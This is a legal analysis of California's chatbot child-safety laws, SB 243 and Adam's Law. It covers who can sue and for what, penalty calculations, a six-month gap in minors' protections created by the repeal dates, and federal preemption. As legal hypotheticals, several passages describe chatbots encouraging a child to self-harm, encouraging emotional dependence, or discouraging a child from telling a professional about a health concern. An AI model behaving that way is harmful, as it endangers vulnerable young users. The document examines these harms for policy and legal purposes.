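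Emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". Gonzalez notes that the law doesn't define this phrase or specify what evidence would prove such distress. In negligence cases, California courts already use the phrase for distress that a reasonable person couldn't cope with. If they apply the same test here, a depressed 13-year-old could lose because a typical person would have coped, even though the chatbot's operator had good reason to expect depressed users.

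The law sets no minimum for physical harm, so if a chatbot encourages a girl to cut herself and she does, she doesn't also have to prove that her distress was serious.

The June analysis gives examples of injuries that might qualify, including self-harm, a worsened mental health condition and a psychological injury that a clinician could diagnose. In one example, a chatbot discourages a child from telling a professional about a health concern, and the child later has a mental health episode.

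The family would also have to show that the violation caused the harm. This could be the hardest part of many cases, because a company can point to bullying, an earlier illness or problems at home. Two children's groups, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Parent Collective, asked lawmakers to copy three enforcement rules from a New York bill:

- If a chatbot encouraged a child to do something self-harmful and the child did it, courts would presume that the chatbot caused the injury unless the company proved otherwise.
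- A family could collect its full damages from any one of several responsible companies.
- Companies couldn't use contracts to avoid liability.

Committee staff worried that the first rule might make the courts appear to favor one side. They noted that the second would work differently in California, where state law divides responsibility for noneconomic harm, such as pain, by each company's share of fault. They thought the third was probably unnecessary, because courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that violate public policy.

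The signed law includes none of these rules. The presumption would have helped families most, since an operator usually knows far more than a family does about how its chatbot works. Neither California law mentions arbitration, so an operator could try to use its terms of service to keep a family's claim out of court.

Two gaps in the wording probably matter less. Adam's Law lets "a child" sue and defines a child as someone under 18, but a court is unlikely to reject a 19-year-old's claim over something that happened to her at 16. The section also doesn't mention children who have died. California's general rules let a dead person's claims pass to their estate or heirs, so parents could probably still sue.

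### What a family can't sue over

The private right of action covers only paragraphs (1) to (5) of Section 21812(d). Public prosecutors can enforce everything in the table.

| Duty | Can a family sue under Adam's Law? |
|---|---|
| Crisis protocol | Yes, for actual harm |
| AI notices, usage reminders and other safeguards | Yes, for actual harm |
| Time limits, memory, notifications and parental controls | Yes, for actual harm |
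| The fourteen conduct rules | Yes, for actual harm |
| Age checks | No |
| Risk assessments and safety policies | No |
| Limits on advertising and personal data | No, except for ads in the chat |
| Audits | No |
| Interface design and incident reports | No |
| Notifying parents and keeping records under Section 21812.5 | No |

The exception for ads exists because one of the conduct rules covers them. If a chatbot shows a child an ad that breaks the limits in Section 21813, and the child suffers actual harm, the family can sue under that rule. The family can't sue over the operator's sale of the child's personal information.

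The last row could be the most painful for families, because parents can't sue an operator under Adam's Law for deleting the conversations of a child who has died. Those conversations might have proved the rest of their case. A judge can penalize a company for destroying evidence that it should have kept for a lawsuit, but that may not help if the company deleted the conversations before anyone expected one.

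Section 21816(c) of Adam's Law also bars any private UCL claim based on a violation of the new chapter, so families can't use the UCL to get around these limits. The UCL normally lets a person who has lost money or property because of an unlawful business practice ask for an injunction and restitution. Without the bar, a father who paid for a chatbot subscription might have sued under the UCL over the sale of his daughter's data. SB 243 has no such bar, so a UCL claim over its remaining duties is still possible.

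Families can still bring ordinary negligence and product liability claims, because Adam's Law adds to other remedies instead of replacing them. A family can't sue directly over a failed age check, but it could argue in a negligence case that the failure shows carelessness. The operator would reply that lawmakers deliberately kept families from enforcing that duty. A court would have to decide whether the limit applies only to claims under the new chapter.

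Earlier drafts were tougher on operators. The version that the Assembly privacy committee analyzed in July allowed punitive damages in both public and private cases, which punish a defendant beyond the plaintiff's losses. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies called the liability rules excessively punitive, partly because prosecutors could have won punitive damages without showing harm.

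The signed law removes punitive damages from both lists of remedies. It still allows "any other relief the court deems proper", but a family would have trouble using that phrase to get punitive damages, since lawmakers deleted them. The family could still seek them in an ordinary injury case if the company acted with malice, oppression or fraud.

Even with these limits, families have more power than under AB 1709, the social media law Newsom signed the same day. Gonzalez notes that only the Attorney General and local prosecutors can enforce AB 1709.

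### A hypothetical with ten missed notices

In this hypothetical example, an operator's system fails to send ten notices to a 14-year-old. Under SB 243, these are three-hour reminders that the operator should have sent while that duty was in force. Under Adam's Law, they are repeats of the AI notice that a court agrees were due.

The girl suffers serious emotional distress and proves that the missing notices caused her $4,000 in damages. In the larger version, 200 children each fail to receive ten notices, and 20 of them suffer the same injury and loss.

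| Scenario | SB 243, damages to families | Adam's Law, damages to families | Adam's Law, maximum penalty if negligent | Adam's Law, maximum penalty if intentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One child, one violation in total | $4,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| One child, ten violations | $10,000 | $4,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| 200 children, one violation each | $80,000 | $80,000 | $1 million | $3 million |
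| 200 children, ten violations each | $200,000 | $80,000 | $10 million | $30 million |

The figures leave out attorney's fees. The SB 243 column depends on how many children can prove an injury. If all 200 could, and each missed reminder counted separately, the total would rise from $200,000 to $2 million. The penalties under Adam's Law don't depend on how many children were injured.

The difference for families is greater when an injury is mild. If the 14-year-old had lost some sleep and could prove only $300 in damages, SB 243 would give her between $1,000 and $10,000, depending on how the court counted the violations. Under Adam's Law she would probably get nothing, because her distress wasn't serious. A public prosecutor could still sue the operator, but none of the penalty would go to her.

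### How courts might count violations

Neither law defines what counts as a single violation, although the count could change a penalty tenfold. Under SB 243, plaintiffs have a fairly strong argument for counting each missed reminder as a violation, because the operator had to send one at least every three hours. The operator could answer that a broken timer is one violation, however many reminders it stops.

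Other California laws are clearer about how to count violations. The state's AI Transparency Act, in *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 22757.4*, treats each day that a company is in violation as "a discrete violation". If a court counted violations of SB 243 the same way, and the ten reminders were due over five days, the girl would get $5,000 for five violations.

Adam's Law sets penalties "per affected child", so a fault that affects 200 children costs more than one that affects a single child. It doesn't specify whether ten missed notices to the same child count as one violation or ten.

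The wording favors counting one violation. The operator must implement "a mechanism" for giving notice, so a missing or broken mechanism looks like one failure. Earlier drafts made each failure to give notice a separate violation, and operators will argue that lawmakers rejected that approach when they deleted it. A prosecutor could reply that the deletion left the question to the courts, but the operators have the better argument. If they are right, the maximum penalty for negligence toward the 200 children in the example is $1 million, not $10 million.

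Violations of SB 243's crisis protocol rule are also hard to count. The law forbids an operator to let its chatbot engage with users unless the operator "maintains a protocol". If an operator has no protocol, every conversation might be a violation. But an operator whose good protocol misses one suicidal message could argue that it still maintained the protocol and so violated nothing.

Failures in age checks could lead to penalties under two laws. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.503* shows that the Digital Age Assurance Act uses the same penalty formula as Adam's Law at half the amounts, with up to $2,500 per affected child for each negligent violation and $7,500 for each intentional one. Only the Attorney General can enforce that Act. An operator that negligently never requests age signals, and so fails to identify 200 children, might owe up to $500,000 under the Act and $1 million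 under Adam's Law, even at one violation per child.

### One crisis under two laws

The two laws overlap most when a child talks about self-harm. In a hypothetical case, a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that she wants to hurt herself. The operator has no working crisis protocol, so she gets no referral, and the chatbot encourages her. She injures herself and needs $30,000 of medical care.

She could sue under SB 243 because the operator let the chatbot engage with her without maintaining a protocol. She could also sue under Adam's Law because the operator had no children's protocol and failed to take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from encouraging self-harm. A public prosecutor could separately seek penalties for the Adam's Law violations.

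She probably couldn't collect the $30,000 twice, because courts generally don't compensate the same loss more than once. For an injury this serious, SB 243 might add little to her award. SB 243 would matter more if the chatbot had failed to refer her but she had suffered only mild distress, because she might then have no claim under Adam's Law but could still seek $1,000 under SB 243.

Families can therefore still enforce the older crisis protocol without meeting the new law's test for emotional harm.

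### Has anyone sued under SB 243?

As of early December 2026, no publicly reported lawsuit appears to have relied on SB 243, though reporters may have missed a complaint that does. No court is known to have ruled on what counts as an injury under the law or how to count violations.

The law firm Gibbs Mura (2026) announced that it had filed a case on 13 August in federal court in Northern California against Character.AI's developer, its two founders and Google. The suit alleges that the chatbots' human-like design encourages emotional dependence and excessive use, and that the platform can contribute to self-harm and sexual exploitation. The announcement doesn't mention SB 243 or report any ruling.

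Lawsuits under SB 243 have probably drawn little attention for a few reasons. The law took effect only in January 2026, so it can't support a claim over earlier events, such as those in *Raine v. OpenAI*. After a very serious injury, a family can also seek full compensation, and perhaps punitive damages, through product liability or negligence. SB 243 is most useful to people with smaller injuries, whose cases seldom make the news.

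### The argument over duplicate lawsuits

One conversation could still lead to two kinds of private claim and a public prosecution, as TechNet complained. In the July analysis, it warned of "duplicative, inconsistent, and abusive litigation". The American Innovators Network said in the June analysis that startups lack the compliance teams that large platforms use to manage overlapping laws.

The final law reduces the risk considerably. Lawmakers removed punitive damages and the rule on counting missed notices, and the repeal leaves SB 243 with fewer duties to sue over. A family can also usually put both claims over one injury in the same complaint, so it has little reason to file two lawsuits.

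Adam's Law has no way to offset one award against another, as TechNet complained. If an operator pays an injured girl $30,000, a prosecutor can still seek the full penalty, and the law doesn't require the judge to subtract that payment. This isn't unusual, because compensation and penalties have different purposes. A drunk driver, for example, can owe both a fine and damages to the person they hit. Inconsistent rulings are a more serious risk, because two courts could disagree about what "periodically" means while an operator is trying to obey both.

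Families and their supporters argue that private suits hold companies accountable. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy wrote in the July analysis that "companies profiting from minors bear responsibility for the harms they cause". In a California Senate press release, Matthew and Maria Raine said chatbots had been "unleashed on our kids with vastly inadequate protections" and called Adam's Law a much-needed step forward.

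The penalties in Section 21816 don't compensate harmed children, which supports the case for private suits. Prosecutors also have limited staff and may prefer a case that affects thousands of children to one in which a single child was badly hurt. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal documents, which matters because most audit reports will never become public.

Gonzalez expects attorney's fees to make individual claims more attractive to lawyers, even without statutory damages. The fees will help most when a child has a serious injury but modest expenses, such as a few months of therapy. They can't help a child whose injury falls below the minimums in Adam's Law, although that child could have sued under SB 243's repealed duties.

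## The six months between repeal and replacement

SB 243's three duties toward minors appear to end six months before their replacements begin. Adam's Law deletes them on 1 January 2027, but operators don't have to follow the new rules on notices, time limits and chatbot conduct until 1 July 2027. In between, neither law requires operators to give minors a separate notice that they are talking to an AI, remind them to take breaks, or try to keep a chatbot from showing them sexually explicit images.

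Under the state constitution, an ordinary California statute takes effect on the first 1 January at least 90 days after its enactment. Newsom signed Adam's Law on 10 September 2026, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the date that Eichen and Leong also give. A statute can set a later operative date, when people have to start obeying a provision. In the signed text on GovBuddy, Sections 21812, 21812.5 and 21813 each have a clause making them operative on 1 July 2027. The amendment to Section 22602 has no such clause, so the deletion it makes applies from 1 January 2027.

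The table shows what an operator that admits children would owe a user it knows is 14.

| Protection | December 2026 | March 2027 | August 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI notice | Always | Only if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human | Always, repeated "periodically" |
| Breaks | Reminder at least every three hours | Nothing | Usage reminders and time limits |
| Sexual material | Reasonable measures against explicit images and direct encouragement | Nothing | Reasonable measures under the new conduct rules |
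| Crisis referral | Yes | Yes | Yes, plus the children's protocol |
| Suitability warning | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No legislator, state agency or lawyer appears to have publicly confirmed or disputed this reading. Eichen and Leong give both dates and say the bill replaces the old provisions. Senator Steve Padilla's office said the bill builds on SB 243 but did not mention the deletion or any dates.

### Probably an accident

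When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed the June draft, the bill already gave operators until 1 July 2027 to comply with most of the new rules. That date left no gap because the draft kept SB 243's duties in force. The first August amendment deleted those duties without delaying the deletion until the July date.

The drafters could have avoided this problem by writing two versions of Section 22602, as they did with the audit section. One would have kept the three duties until 30 June, and the other would have taken over on 1 July.

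Gizmodo reports that the bill was also amended on the Friday before it passed, to narrow the situations in which families could sue. With so much else in dispute, a missing date in a one-page amendment would have been easy to overlook.

Someone may have wanted the gap, since TechNet had complained about having to follow two sets of rules. But ending the overlap didn't require ending the old duties early. Operators had already built the reminders, and leaving them on for six more months would have taken little effort. Forlini reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon all took part in the negotiations, but a source familiar with the talks couldn't disclose which points were most contentious. There is no public evidence that any of the five companies asked for the gap.

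Reading the deletion as taking effect in July would strain the bill's text. The Legislature wrote the July date into three other sections of the bill but left it out of this one, and courts are usually reluctant to add words that a legislature omitted. A judge who thought the gap was a mistake could still try that reading, because lawmakers plainly meant to replace the duties.

### What still protects children

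SB 243's general AI notice, crisis protocol and suitability warning remain in force without a break. The right to sue for at least $1,000 per violation of those duties also continues.

The general notice might protect children slightly more than the table suggests. A family could argue that when the user is 8, the test should be what a reasonable 8-year-old would believe. The statute doesn't mention age, so a court could accept or reject this argument, and it would be weak for a 16-year-old.

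Ordinary negligence and product liability law also applies throughout. An operator that switched off a working filter for explicit images on 1 January would have trouble justifying that decision to a jury. Another 2025 law, AB 316, stops companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But a family bringing these claims must prove real damage and isn't entitled to a fixed sum.

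Criminal laws on child sexual abuse material and on giving harmful sexual material to minors don't change either. They are a poor substitute for the deleted duty because they generally depend on what a person knew, and a chatbot can make a picture for a 14-year-old without anyone at the company seeing it.

### Age checks without the protections

Section 21811 requires an operator to determine users' ages or give everyone the children's protections. It applies from 1 January 2027, and public prosecutors can enforce it from that date. The protections are in Sections 21812(d) and 21813, which no one has to comply with until July.

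An operator that determines ages could learn in February that a user is between 13 and 15 and owe her none of the new protections. SB 243's duties toward known minors end on the same day that operators will start to learn that far more of their users are minors. That knowledge still matters in a negligence case, because a company that knew a user was a child will find it harder to argue that her injury was unforeseeable.

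The position of an operator that chooses to protect everyone is stranger, and there are two ways to read it:

- **The protections apply to it early.** Section 21811(b) requires it to "apply the protections afforded to children" under the other two sections. On this reading, the reference brings in their text from January. An operator that avoided age checks would have to give every user, including adults, a two-hour daily limit for six months before its competitors had to give one to children.
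- **There is nothing to apply yet.** The other sections don't afford children any protections until they become operative. An operator could then choose this option in January, change nothing, and switch to age checks in July.

The second reading fits the July date better, but it means the January start would have almost no effect on any operator that wants to wait. The first reading would close the gap between repeal and replacement only for operators that chose the harder option. Under either reading, the Digital Age Assurance Act will require app developers to request age signals from January.

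The delay also affects new products. A chatbot already on the market in July won't need a risk assessment until it changes substantially, so companies planning a launch that summer have a reason to launch sooner.

### What operators have announced

No large operator appears to have announced what it will do about SB 243's reminders and filters between January and July. Several already have their own protections and may leave them on.

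OpenAI has given the most detail. O'Leary wrote that ChatGPT for Teens applies automatically when OpenAI's system estimates that a user is under 18, or when the user states an age from 13 to 17, and that users can't turn its protections off. In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2026) listed break reminders, Quiet Hours, Study Hours and stronger defaults on sexual and graphic content. It also cited its rules for model behavior with users under 18, which prohibit romantic engagement and claims to be human. These measures largely overlap with the three deleted duties, though the letter doesn't specify how often the reminders appear.

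The July analysis lists measures by other companies:

- Google strengthened content enforcement for teenagers who use Gemini.
- Meta restricted sensitive topics and limited which chatbots teenagers can use.
- Snap blocked drug-related keywords and let parents restrict its My AI chatbot.
- xAI launched a Kids Mode for Grok that filters mature topics.
- Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18.

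Anthropic also bars minors. Forlini writes that the company "was able to negotiate out of having to abide by the bill" for this reason. That slightly overstates the exemption, because the age rules also cover operators that bar children.

Large companies probably won't remove safeguards that they will need again in July, especially while families are suing some of these companies. Small companion apps are more likely to drop the three-hour reminder if they added it only because SB 243 required it. Voluntary measures are also harder to enforce. If a company advertised a safeguard and secretly dropped it, someone might sue over the misleading advertisement, but a company that announced the change would avoid that problem.

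### Claims over failures in 2026

The repeal may also end some claims over what operators did while the three duties were in force. Under an old rule that California courts follow, if the Legislature repeals a statute without a saving clause (a provision that keeps existing claims alive), claims based solely on that statute end unless they have reached a final judgment. Lawsuits already filed can therefore fail, including those on appeal.

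The California Supreme Court applied this rule in *Governing Board v. Mann* (1977). A school district had dismissed a teacher over a marijuana conviction. While the case was pending, the Legislature withdrew the district's power to rely on such a conviction, and the court held that the dismissal could not stand. Deleting part of a section can have the same effect as repealing a whole statute, because section 9605 of the Government Code treats words that an amendment leaves out as repealed.

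Several exceptions could help a family with a claim from 2026:

- **A saving clause.** Adam's Law has no express one. Section 21817 preserves duties and remedies "imposed under other law", but that seems to mean other laws still in force, so it probably doesn't rescue duties that the same bill deletes.
- **Re-enactment.** Courts can treat a rule as continuous if lawmakers repeal it and enact substantially the same rule at the same time. This argument is best for the AI notice, which Adam's Law largely repeats for children. It is much weaker for the three-hour reminder, which has no close equivalent. The six-month gap and the new limits on family lawsuits hurt the argument for all three duties.
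- **Claims that don't depend on the statute.** Negligence and product liability claims survive. California courts can presume that someone who broke a safety law was careless, so a plaintiff might still use a 2026 violation as part of a negligence case. The operator would probably argue that the repeal ended that presumption as well.

Families could also argue from the structure of SB 243 that they can still sue over violations from before the repeal. Adam's Law deletes the duties but leaves the right to sue in Section 22605, which covers injuries from "a violation of this chapter". A missed reminder in October 2026 was a violation when it happened, and courts normally presume that a new law doesn't change the legal consequences of past conduct. An operator would reply that the right to sue has no effect once the duties are gone, and that *Mann* treats repeals differently from other new laws.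 The operator's position looks somewhat stronger, but no court has decided the question for SB 243.

Suppose a 15-year-old can prove that three missed reminders in October 2026 caused her $300 in damages. If each one counts as a violation, SB 243 entitles her to $3,000. If the repeal ends her claim, she gets nothing under SB 243, and she can't recover under Adam's Law because its rules weren't operative yet. In a negligence case she would normally recover only the $300, which is too little for a lawyer to take the case.

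Suing before the end of December wouldn't solve her problem, because she couldn't get a final judgment in time. A claim that the same operator had no crisis protocol would be unaffected, because that duty continues. No lawsuit under SB 243 is publicly known, so the question may matter to very few families.

### Dates from 2026 to 2032

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect, including the three duties toward known minors |
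| 10 September 2026 | Newsom signs Adam's Law |
| 1 January 2027 | The three duties end; Section 21811 and the Digital Age Assurance Act begin |
| 1 July 2027 | Sections 21812, 21812.5 and 21813 become operative; annual reports under SB 243 begin |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for the first interface tests and for the Attorney General's complaint channel |
| 1 January 2029 | First audits of existing chatbots are due; auditors must register under AB 1405 |
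| 1 January 2032 | The audit exemption for operators with revenue under $500 million ends |

### Could a court delay the new rules?

As of early December 2026, no lawsuit against Adam's Law as a whole has been publicly reported, though one could still be filed before July. In October, NetChoice sued over a different California law, which will soon require social media platforms to show mental health warnings. NetChoice argues that the state can't force services to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. Bilyk (2026) also covers the case in *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*.

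The same argument could be made against the notices in Adam's Law, but it would be weaker. Telling a child that a chatbot is AI is a plain statement of fact, while companies dispute whether social media harms mental health. SB 243's suitability warning is closer to the labels that NetChoice opposes.

A successful legal challenge could make the gap much longer. If a judge blocked Section 21812 in June 2027, SB 243's duties wouldn't automatically return, because the deletion is in a separate section of the bill and the bill is severable. The state could argue that lawmakers wouldn't have deleted the old duties if they had known the new ones would fail. California courts consider this when deciding which parts of a law can stand alone, so the argument could succeed.

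### Federal preemption

Congress could override the law, but neither of the two main proposals reported in 2026 appears to have been enacted. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.). According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".

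That wording would probably not affect most of Adam's Law, because time limits and parental controls apply to the service a company offers, however it developed the model. The risk assessment is more likely to be affected, since it covers a chatbot's design. If a three-year ban began in 2027, it could also cover the first audits in 2029.

A Senate draft could go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the draft would override state AI laws while imposing a federal duty of care on AI companies. How much of Adam's Law survived would depend on the final wording and on any exception for child safety. Section 21818 keeps the chapter from requiring anything that violates federal law, but it can't protect the chapter from a federal law that overrides it.

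OpenAI's position on state AI laws has changed. In 2025, when Congress was considering a moratorium on such laws, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, supported the goal of a national approach, according to Forlini. O'Leary now presents California's law as a way to set a standard "in the absence of federal action", so OpenAI could still prefer a federal law later.

### A bill to close the gap

No bill to correct the dates can be pending yet, because the 2025–26 session has ended and the new Legislature first meets on 7 December 2026. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, too late to help. Lawmakers would therefore need an urgency bill, which takes effect immediately but requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

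A bill to close the gap may well get the two-thirds vote it would need, which is 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. Adam's Law passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to Padilla's office. Timing is harder, because the state constitution generally bars lawmakers from acting on a bill until its 31st day. Even a bill introduced on the first day of the session would probably leave a gap of at least a week.

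A bill to close the gap would only need to restore Section 22602(c) until 1 July 2027, though it could also add a saving clause for claims from 2026. But reopening Adam's Law would carry some risk for its supporters, because companies that want a later start or looser time limits could ask for those changes in the same bill.
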